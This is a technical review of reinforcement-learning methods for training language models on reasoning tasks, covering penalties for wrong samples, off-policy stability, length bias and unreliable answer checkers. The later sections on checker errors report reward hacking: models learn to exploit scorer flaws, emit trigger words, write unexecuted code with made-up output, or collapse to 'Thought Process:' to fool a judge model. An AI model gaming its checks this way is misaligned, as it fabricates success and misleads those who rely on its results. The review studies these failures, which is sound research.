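Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, add one imaginary sample with a reward of 1 to every group before computing the mean and standard deviation. It has no text, so training can't make it more likely, but it raises the standard against which GRPO measures the real samples. For a group of eight:

| Correct samples | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in NGRPO |
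|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 and −0.35 | +1.76 and −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

With one correct sample, the rewards including the imaginary one are two 1s and seven 0s. Their mean is 0.22 and their standard deviation 0.44, so the correct sample gets (1 − 0.22)/0.44 = 1.76 and each wrong one gets −0.22/0.44 = −0.50. With no correct sample, the mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.33, which gives every sample −0.33. (These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of samples. The formula printed in the paper divides by the full number and would give 1.87, −0.53 and −0.35.)

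The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, but in NGRPO the sum is negative unless every sample is correct. To keep the negative sum from destabilising training, Nan and colleagues let one update lower a token's probability by at most 16% but raise it by up to 24%.

LENS and NGRPO both did better than GRPO. The figures are in per cent:

| Method | Model | Test | Pass@1, GRPO → method | Pass@k, GRPO → method |
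|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 54.1 → 56.6 | 72.7 → 75.3 (k = 16) |
| LENS | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 67.1 → 68.6 | 82.7 → 84.4 (k = 16) |
| NGRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 76.2 → 76.7 | 95.2 → 96.5 (k = 256) |
| NGRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC23 | 59.9 → 61.7 | 95.0 → 100.0 (k = 256) |
| NGRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.9 | 53.3 → 60.0 (k = 256) |

The largest increase, on AIME, is two problems out of 30.

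Both methods also change the advantages in mixed groups, so these gains don't all come from all-wrong groups. In a single run with different training data, Feng and colleagues applied LENS only to the all-wrong groups. Llama's pass@1 rose from 56.9% to 58.1%, compared with 58.6% for the full method. Nan and colleagues summarised the whole pass@k curve in one score, which on AIME was 28.3 for GRPO, 30.5 for NGRPO without the all-wrong groups and 31.3 with them. All-wrong groups therefore account for most of LENS's gain at pass@1 but only about a quarter of NGRPO's gain on AIME.

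### The case for leaving these groups alone

When every solution in a group is wrong, penalizing them lowers their probability, but there is no correct sample to show where that probability should go. *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues that giving such groups zero advantage is useful because it avoids spurious updates. NOPO, a method for unreliable checkers, also gives them zero weight. According to the theory in *BroRL* (2025), penalties in a mostly wrong batch can do harm if most of the probability on unsampled tokens is on wrong ones.

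Nie and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. They studied the simplest possible rule, +1 for a correct sample and −1 for a wrong one, and proved that the average update from all-wrong groups points in the direction

$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

where ∇p is the direction that makes correct solutions as a whole more likely. On average, then, penalising these groups helps, as long as p isn't zero.

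But ∇p shrinks with p. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the average push towards correct solutions becomes about a hundred times weaker, while the penalty on each sample stays the same. On a problem the model almost never solves, nearly all of the update is noise that moves probability among wrong solutions. Both sides can therefore be right if they are describing problems of different difficulty.

Strong penalties have sometimes worked well and sometimes ruined training. With four samples per problem, a model trained with Nie's rule reached 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% for a GRPO variant and 25.5% before training. With eight samples, the scores were closer, at 85.8% for Nie's rule and 81.7% for the GRPO variant. The rule also rewards groups in which every answer is correct, so these results don't isolate the effect of penalising failures. In the best run, the model improved from 25.5%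 to 90.1% in 200 steps, so it could probably solve most of these problems from the start.

Nan and colleagues, by contrast, show a run that collapsed under Weighted-REINFORCE, which also gives every wrong sample −1, including those in all-wrong groups. They cite the study by Xiong's team, in which plain REINFORCE did much worse when it kept all-wrong groups than when it discarded them.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add several imaginary rewards to a group only when all its real samples have the same mark. When they did this for all-wrong groups alone, with five runs per method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 58.6% to 63.2%. In another experiment, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 67.1% when they dropped all groups with uniform marks, 68.3% when they replaced those groups with newly sampled ones, which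 took 1.8 times as much sampling, and 74.1% when they added imaginary rewards instead.

The baseline's poor performance weakens this evidence for penalties. GRPO training lowered the 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy from 80.2% to 49.8%, and with the improved method it still fell to 59.3%. Something besides all-wrong groups was damaging these models, and the imaginary rewards may have partly offset that damage. The result also fits poorly with NGRPO, which did best with a single imaginary sample. With four, its AIME score fell to 28.9, barely above GRPO's.

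Small penalties on groups of answers that are all wrong generally seem to help a little, at least for models that already solve many of the problems. Large penalties are risky over long training runs.

### Starting from part of a successful solution

The other approach is to get some correct attempts, either by making the problem easier or, most simply, by trying more often. Zhang's team keeps sampling solutions to a failed problem, two at a time, until one is correct or they reach the sampling limit. This and other efficiency measures cut the computing needed for training by about 48% without lowering accuracy. But more sampling is impractical when the model fails hundreds of times in a row.

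For such problems, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, start the model partway through a solution that once worked. Their method, PrefixRL, has three steps:

1. Sample each hard problem until one correct solution turns up, or take one from an earlier run or another model.
2. Cut that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and append each beginning to the problem.
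3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on these three versions and on the original problem, training only on the text that the model writes itself.

Because of the last step, the model never learns to copy the old solution, which it would have been very unlikely to write. The beginning of that solution only has to get the model past the hard part. In the five problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted, accuracy stayed near zero until the given text included a key idea, such as the right theorem, and then jumped. This may explain why the good steps of a failed solution helped so little in the work on intervention training, since a failed solution may never reach the key idea.

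Training with partial solutions is useful only if the model can also succeed without them. Setlur and colleagues therefore trained some models only on problems with a partial solution, and these models improved on the original problems too. The models did more than memorise the given strategy. On one problem, about 90% of responses at first used a theorem that appeared in many of the partial solutions. Over training, the model used the theorem less and switched to an approach that had appeared in under 2% of responses. The same shift occurred when it solved the problem from scratch.

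The main test used 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model, already trained to reason at length, had failed in all 512 attempts. The strongest baseline fine-tuned the model on the same correct solutions that PrefixRL used, then applied reinforcement learning. PrefixRL matched that baseline's accuracy on the training problems with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, and its final accuracy on them was more than 45 points higher. On AIME 2025, its pass@1 was 12 points higher. Llama learned about as well from the beginnings of solutions written by a Qwen model as from the beginnings of its own.

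The amount of help matters because the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group succeeds, just as they are when every attempt fails. *AutoScaffold* (2026) shows that the signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the beginning of a solution the model is given during training to keep success near 50%, then gradually removes this help.

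Hints are a lighter form of help. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a hint only when every attempt in a group fails, then resamples all but one of the attempts. But *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that physics models lost the benefit of such hints once the hints were removed, and that a block of text with no useful content worked about as well. The paper also tried rewarding partial work in all-wrong groups, but at full scale the model learned to exploit flaws in the scorer.

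### Learning easier problems first

A curriculum can also help a model solve a problem it always gets wrong. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a maze-like puzzle in which ten paths of ten points each leave a centre, and the model must find the one that leads to a given end. The model never succeeded, and four reinforcement learning methods failed to teach it. One was VinePPO, whose step values were all zero because no continuation succeeded. Another penalises failures heavily when success is rare, and on an easier version of the puzzle it made the model repeat the same characters.

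Mixing in puzzles with five paths of five points solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Some other easy puzzles did not work. After training with two-path puzzles, the model often explored only two paths, and puzzles with paths of two points taught it to look up the answer directly. An easier problem seems to help only if it requires the same skill as the hard one.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine a curriculum with a stronger teacher. Each round has three stages:

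1. Sample up to 256 solutions to every training problem and sort the problems by how soon a correct one appears.
2. Fine-tune the model on teacher solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solves and ten that it just fails to solve.
3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes unsolved problems but also enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

After three rounds, the average pass@256 of five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 had risen by 9.8 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models could now solve 226 of the 538 test problems that they had previously failed in all 256 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must have lost the ability to solve about 38 others.

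The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the 60 teacher solutions. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did better on two of the three tests. Some starting scores are also low, such as 15.2% on MATH500 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish answers in the expected form.

### Which approach gains more

Neither PrefixRL nor Cai's curriculum was compared with LENS or NGRPO, so their larger gains don't settle the question. The closest to a direct comparison is in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), whose method puts material from a teacher into the prompt. This method outperformed LENS on text, image and video tasks when both used the same GRPO set-up and Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. But LENS uses no teacher, so the comparison also measures the value of the teacher's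 information. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) also uses a teacher, adding its correct solutions for groups in which every answer is wrong.

The two approaches may also suit different problems. The model had failed each of PrefixRL's training problems 512 times, and at such low success rates a penalty barely moves it towards correct solutions. Many of the all-wrong groups in Feng's run probably came from problems that the model sometimes solves. On those problems a penalty has a stronger effect, and it needs neither a teacher nor an old solution.

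## Old samples and unstable training

Sampling solutions takes a lot of compute, so developers usually make several updates on each batch, and some reuse samples from much earlier in training. With each update, the model differs more from the version that generated the samples. Old correct samples do little harm, but an old wrong sample can keep changing the model long after it has stopped making that mistake. In several experiments, training then collapsed.

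### A penalty with no end point

Rewarding a sample has a natural end, because a probability cannot rise above one, but a penalty on its log-probability has none.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, each with a probability of 0.50, and training reuses one stored answer again and again with a step size of 1. The push is the amount by which the next update changes that answer's logit, which is 1 − p:

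| Updates so far | Rewarded answer: probability | Next push | Penalised answer: probability | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00000001 | 1.00 |

The reward weakens as the rewarded answer becomes more likely, but the penalty reaches full strength when the penalized answer's probability is already close to zero. From the third update on, each penalty divides that probability by about seven. This does no damage when there are only two answers, because the other answer gains the lost probability. But a language model uses the same parameters to produce all its text, so repeatedly lowering one logit also changes text unrelated to the mistake.

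On-policy training avoids most of this problem because a model rarely samples answers to which it assigns low probability. But a stored sample stays in the data even after the model has become very unlikely to generate it.

However, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that strictly on-policy training has to wait for each sample to be marked, which can take minutes or even hours for a program or a web task, and then discard the sample after one update.

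### Weakening the penalty as the sample fades

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, weight each wrong sample by how likely it still is. Their method, TOPR, uses the gradient

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},\, 1\right) \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where μ is the model that wrote the samples. A wrong sample that has become ten times less likely gets a tenth of the penalty. In the example above, ten tapered penalties would lower the answer's probability to 0.026 instead of 0.00000001. For long solutions the taper acts quickly, since the ratio is a product over tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls to 0.13.

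Correct samples keep a weight of 1, because multiplying them by the same ratio would give the weakest reward where it is most needed, to correct solutions that the model has become unlikely to write.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, with 16 samples for each GSM8K training problem and no fresh samples during training. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, then degraded it until most outputs lacked an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most samples soon drifted outside the range in which it still learns from them. DPO did better than both but scored well below TOPR. Training on correct samples alone was stable but also ended substantially below TOPR. TOPR's advantage over this method came from problems that the model otherwise solved rarely or never.

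Unexpectedly, weighting all samples by the unlimited ratio worked as well in this set-up as using the taper's upper limit of 1. But when Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong samples to 60% and loosened a standard safeguard that limits the size of each update, TOPR still improved the model, while the unlimited version increased its bad outputs from 12% to 31%. Ordinary safeguards can therefore hide how close a run is to failing.

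With the taper in place, accuracy was highest when correct samples made up an effective 10–20% of the data, whether their actual share was 10% or 50%. For a half-correct dataset, an effective 10% means giving each wrong sample nine times the weight of a correct one, close to the ratio in Zhu's Weighted-REINFORCE. Another test used only the first correct sample out of 64 per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Over repeated rounds, this reached 79.6% on GSM8K, against 75.4% with samples chosen at random. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct samples were scarce.

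### Lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues leave out the probability ratio and change what counts as an average result. Their method, AsymRE, gives each sample the weight

$$r(x,y) - (\hat V + \delta V)$$

where V̂ is the mean reward of the group and δV is slightly negative. For Alice's apples, with rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is −0.25, so each correct sample gets +1.25 and each wrong one −0.75. The three rewards and the five penalties then both total 3.75. Setting δV to −0.1 changes the weights to +1.35 and −0.65, for totals of 4.05 and 3.25.

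Arnal and colleagues proved that, for a model that can set the probability of each answer separately, a baseline below the mean reward leads to a better policy that still uses many answers. Once the baseline reaches the mean, the policy generally shrinks to a single answer. In a simulation with 100 options, the number still in use dropped to one just as the baseline crossed the mean.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and refreshed the samples only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the ordinary baseline collapsed, while runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 were more stable. Lowering it further slowed learning, so stronger penalties were useful until they made training unstable.

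*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the method as light fine-tuning on every stored sample, including the wrong ones, because lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to each sample's weight. This keeps the model near the one that generated the data. Le Roux and colleagues object to such baselines because staying near the old model limits how much training can improve on it.

An outside test of AsymRE gave mixed results. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics sets after training on old samples, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored nine points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but more than four points lower on both AMC23 and AIME 2025.

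### Adjusting the limits during training

GRPO uses a different protection called clipping, which it inherits from PPO. Clipping divides a token's current probability by its probability at sampling. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the token stops contributing to updates that would push the ratio further out. With that range, a wrong token sampled at a probability of 0.50 stops receiving penalties once its probability falls below 0.40.

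Training on old samples can become unstable even with clipping. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, trained with GRPO on samples of increasing age. With older samples, the model's output lost variety faster and training became less stable, to the point of sudden collapse. They found that tokens from wrong samples outnumbered those from correct ones and dominated the updates, because early in training the model fails more often than it succeeds and writes longer solutions to problems it finds hard.

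The fixed clipping range adds to the imbalance. A correct token sampled at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping blocks further increases, so rare but useful tokens gain little from each batch.

*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in training that samples and updates at the same time. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but if the sampling probabilities are not recorded, correct and wrong samples can enter the loss at different scales and no longer cancel out.

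BAPO changes the limits at every update:

1. Start with a narrow range and measure what share of the loss comes from correct samples.
2. If the share is below a target, raise the upper limit a little, which admits more rewards for tokens that have already become more likely.
3. Once the upper limit reaches its maximum, raise the lower limit instead, so that penalties stop sooner.
4. Update the model when the share reaches the target or the limits can't move any further.

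In preliminary tests with fixed clipping limits, raising the upper limit improved accuracy and slowed the loss of variety. Relaxing the lower limit, which lets penalties continue for longer, did the opposite. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, BAPO outperformed both GRPO and a version with a fixed higher upper limit at every sample age tested. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO scored 87.1% on AIME 2024 and 80.0% on AIME 2025, but Xi and colleagues compare these scores with those of other developers' models, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the clipping contributed.

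### Penalising nearby mistakes only

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, explain why a moderate penalty can improve a model when a stronger one destroys it. Let ρ be the total penalty divided by the total reward, m<sub>+</sub> the point to which correct samples alone would lead the model, and m<sub>−</sub> the weighted average of the wrong samples. With a fixed dataset, training settles at

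$$m^{*} = m_{+} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_{+} - m_{-})$$

Penalties therefore push the model past m<sub>+</sub>, away from its mistakes. At ρ = 0.5 it settles past m<sub>+</sub> by the distance between the two points, and at ρ = 0.9 by nine times that distance. At ρ = 1 it drifts without settling, and above 1 no stable resting point exists. AsymRE reaches the same boundary when the baseline equals the mean, because rewards and penalties then balance exactly. In a language model the resting point can disappear before this boundary, since probabilities can't fall below zero.

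Their method, DRPO, measures how remote a wrong solution is from the current model by D, the average of −log π over its tokens. It multiplies the penalty by

$$\exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{\max(D-\tau,\,0)}{c}\right)$$

where τ is a threshold and λ/c sets how fast the penalty fades. With τ = 1 and λ/c = 1, for example, a solution with D = 1 gets the full penalty, one with D = 2 gets 37% of it and one with D = 4 gets 5%.

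TOPR measures how much a solution's probability has changed since it was sampled, so a wrong solution that had a low probability from the start still gets the full penalty at first. DRPO would weaken that penalty immediately. This difference should matter most for mistakes that another model or a program wrote.

A simulation supports the focus on remote mistakes. Removing or capping the penalties on remote wrong actions prevented the collapse, as did shrinking all penalties, but removing the penalties on nearby wrong actions left it almost unchanged. However, the simulation used continuous actions, for which the push grows without limit as an action becomes more remote, whereas for a token it levels off at 1.

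The language test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a fixed collection of correct and wrong solutions that they never refreshed:

| Treatment of wrong solutions | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|
| Removed | 14.0 |
| All penalties shrunk equally | 14.2 |
| AsymRE | 14.4 |
| A variant of TOPR | 14.4 |
| DRPO | 15.7 |
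| DPO | 8.5 |

DRPO scored only about 1.5 points higher than either removing the penalties or shrinking them all. That comparison used two runs per setting and reported each method's best setting. With one answer per puzzle, DRPO solved 7.6% of the puzzles and the TOPR variant solved 7.5%.

### What large training runs do

DeepSeek chose a blunter rule for its largest open model of late 2025. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, training drops a wrong solution entirely when

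$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} > \delta$$

With a δ of 0.1, for example, a wrong solution would drop out once its tokens had become about 10% less likely on average. Correct solutions stay in however far the model has moved. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The company also keeps ordinary clipping, and reports that the rule stabilised training in certain scenarios that would otherwise have been unstable. It observed this in practice and does not report a measured comparison with the other remedies.

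Later reports from 2026 differ on whether to keep the rule. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2026) trains models to write low-level programs for graphics processors. Each program must compile and run before it is scored, and the model may revise it over several turns, so samples quickly become outdated. *MusaCoder* still filters whole sequences, but it uses a different estimate of drift, meant to detect severe cases more accurately.

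*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with an objective that has no such mask. The objective multiplies each token's update by the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. This ratio has an upper limit but no lower one, so a wrong token that has become ten times less likely gets a tenth of the penalty. TOPR reduces penalties in a similar way, but *Ring-Zero* does so separately for each token. Unlike TOPR, it also reduces the reward for a correct token that has become less likely.

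A third option is to consider the direction of an update as well as how far the model has drifted. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) blocks a token's update only if the model's whole distribution at that position has drifted too far and the update would increase the drift. The rule treats correct and wrong samples alike, so a penalty still applies if it moves the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The rule improved training across several model sizes. None of these reports compares its rule with DeepSeek's on the same run, so it is unclear which works best at scale.

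### When two programs disagree about the same model

Samples can be off-policy even before the first update. Developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model, and small differences in rounding and implementation make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, training on wrong samples widened this gap even without extra weight on them. In A3PO, the mismatch increased when the extra weight started larger or faded more slowly.

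Rounding may explain some of the effect. A rounding error of 0.01 in a logit shifts a probability of 0.5 by 0.0025, but one of 0.99 by only about 0.0001. Penalties keep the model's choices more evenly spread, so more tokens have mid-range probabilities, which rounding shifts more. The gap could therefore grow even if nothing has gone wrong, although a larger gap still makes the training data less accurate.

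DeepSeek's rule also covers this mismatch, because it takes π<sub>old</sub> from the sampling program. DeepSeek removes two sources of the mismatch directly as well. Its models activate only some of their parts for each token, and the sampling and training programs can select different parts, so training reuses the selection made during sampling. If sampling excluded very unlikely tokens, training excludes them too.

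In the trillion-parameter run, the mismatch grew as solutions became longer. Tang, Cao and colleagues reduced it by returning for one stage to training only on correct solutions. They took the shortest correct solution to each problem, cut the parts that the model judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They then resumed reinforcement learning from this model, which had a much smaller mismatch.

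### Why wrong answers can get longer

GRPO also penalises long wrong solutions less per token than short ones. Its loss averages over the tokens of each solution, so it divides the solution's advantage by the number of tokens. A wrong solution with an advantage of −0.77 gets a penalty of 0.00385 per token if it has 200 tokens, but only 0.000385 if it has 2,000. Training therefore favours longer wrong solutions. It also favours shorter correct ones, because they get a larger reward per token.

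Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this explains part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division by length in five widely used open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO's responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy.

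*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that, in a form of repeated fine-tuning, training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. But length doesn't seem to explain the differences in accuracy, because the pattern of results stayed the same when *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* repeated its comparison of correct-only and wrong-only training with the corrected loss.

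The correction hasn't become standard. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops the standard deviation but keeps the division by length. Tang, Cao and colleagues left out the division at first because they wanted long correct solutions to count for more. They brought it back once the model reasoned at length, to stop its solutions from growing without limit. This and Liu's result can both hold, though they seem opposed, because removing the division has two effects. It stops long mistakes from being penalized less, but it also gives long correct solutions a larger total reward. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether longer solutions are more often right.

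## When right and wrong are marked unreliably

Most of the methods so far assume that the checker marks final answers correctly. But checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. Suppose sample 2 for Alice's apples ends in "four" and the checker rejects it because it doesn't match "4". Rejection fine-tuning would only lose one correct solution. GRPO would make that solution less likely, because its advantage would be −0.58 instead of +1.29. If the checker instead accepted sample 4, which wrongly answers 5, that sample's advantage would be +1.00 rather than −0.77.

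A false rejection does the most harm on an easy problem. If all eight samples are correct and the checker rejects one, that sample gets −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

The two errors also have different effects over a training run. A false acceptance leads the model to produce one kind of wrong solution more often, so the checker rewards it more often. A false rejection makes one kind of correct solution rarer, but the model can often switch to another kind that the checker accepts.

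### How often checkers reject correct answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often correct answers were marked wrong on Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote four solutions to each problem, and a widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 that had an answer in the required place. Two language models then rechecked the rejected answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract presents it as a share of all responses. Correct answers were usually rejected because of their wording, formatting or notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

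The same checker wrongly rejected about 20% of samples when the team trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 5,000 harder problems. Early in training, it marked every sample wrong on 50% of the problems, but every sample was actually wrong on only 35%. So about 30% of the problems that appeared to have no correct solution had at least one.

TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. This adds 6% to training time. It raised the average over four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain comes from one test, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the averages rose by only 0.2 and 1.6 points, even though the team had chosen training problems on which the rules were known to fail.

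Checkers can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of unreliable marking. In one of them, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to 500 MATH problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of the correct ones and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some language models approve a response consisting of a single colon.

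*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) proposes proving false rejections without a human judge by rewriting the reference answer in an equivalent form and seeing whether the checker still accepts it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of this kind in which four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers. An average error rate doesn't show which forms of answer a checker rejects, so a checker that rejects 6% of correct answers overall may be rejecting nearly every answer of one particular form.

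### What each error does to training

Random errors are the easier case. Let ρ<sup>+</sup> be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong solution and ρ<sup>−</sup> the chance that it rejects a correct one. If r* is the true mark, 1 or 0, the average mark r is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid r^*\,] = \rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\, r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ρ<sup>+</sup> and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − ρ<sup>+</sup> − ρ<sup>−</sup>. With 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, J is 0.7, so training should be slower but move in the same direction. At J = 0 the marks carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training on them favors wrong answers.

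Some experiments fit this well. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on 500 MATH problems after training with the marks reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with reliable marks. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the marks were reversed on 30% of questions, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and then learned nearly as well as usual. According to Gupta and Joshi, when it rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

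False acceptances had worse effects. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything the models wrote, so its marks no longer distinguished one sample from another, and accuracy stopped rising. Another checker accepted any solution that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then did mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a reliable checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that was never run and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

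The error rate before training did not predict these results well, because a rare trigger can still take over if the model learns to produce it. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. Triggers can also take over when nobody has tampered with the checker. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker was a language model that was easily misled by openings that sound like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

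False acceptances may not always be the worse error. The evidence that they are worse is strongest for those a model can learn to cause. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports a programming experiment in which a checker that rarely rejected correct programs still gave poor training rewards, but notes that this comparison doesn't separate the two errors.

### Checks that can only prove a solution wrong

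A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-sided verifiability and proposes NOPO, a method that penalises rejected samples and never rewards accepted ones.

They first measured how often such checks err in each direction. For code, the training reward came from the few public tests that accompany a problem, and the true mark came from the full set, which also includes hidden tests. The public tests never rejected a correct program, because they are part of the full set. But 20% to 67% of the programs they accepted were wrong, depending on the problems and the model.

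That share can be high even when the tests catch most mistakes. On the TACO problems, the public tests caught 88% of Qwen3-4B's wrong programs. The figures imply that only about 6 in 100 programs were correct and that about 11 of the 94 wrong ones passed, so more wrong programs than correct ones passed the tests.

NOPO's loss for a problem with G samples, of which the checker accepts n<sup>+</sup>, is

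$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \frac{n^{+}}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{y\ \text{rejected}} \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left( 1 + \left( \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\!\beta} \right)$$

The sum is negative preference optimisation, a method for making models forget unwanted text. Its penalty weakens as a rejected solution becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, here a frozen copy of the model from before this training. With β = 0.1, the value used, the push on log π falls to half its initial strength when the solution has become about 59,000 times less likely. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, this means each token has become about 1.1% less likely on average.

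The factor n<sup>+</sup>/G is new. For Alice's apples it is 3/8, so each of the five rejected samples gets 3/8 of the usual penalty. If the checker accepts nothing, the factor is zero and the group has no effect. A group with one accepted sample in eight gets the same total penalty as a group with seven. Without the factor, the first group's total would be seven times the second's.

The accepted samples still have some influence, because their number sets the strength of the penalty and because they can gain the probability that rejected samples lose, even when they are wrong. But training does not directly reward any wrong answer that was accepted.

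The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of programming problems, on logic puzzles and on olympiad mathematics. For the puzzles, the check covered only the form of the answer and the permitted values, not the clues. For mathematics, the model looked for errors in its own solutions. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

| Problems | Accepted samples that were wrong | Wrong samples caught | Pass@16 before training | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | NOPO |
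|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 64.5 | 87.9 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| CodeContests | 20.7 | 91.3 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.0 | 89.2 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 73.0 | 34.8 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.3 | 12.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| Average | | | 46.9 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 |

NOPO gained least on OlympiadBench, where the model caught only one in eight of its own wrong solutions and so had little to learn from. With Qwen3-8B, which caught 9%, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO on this benchmark. On the other four sets, NOPO came first with both models.

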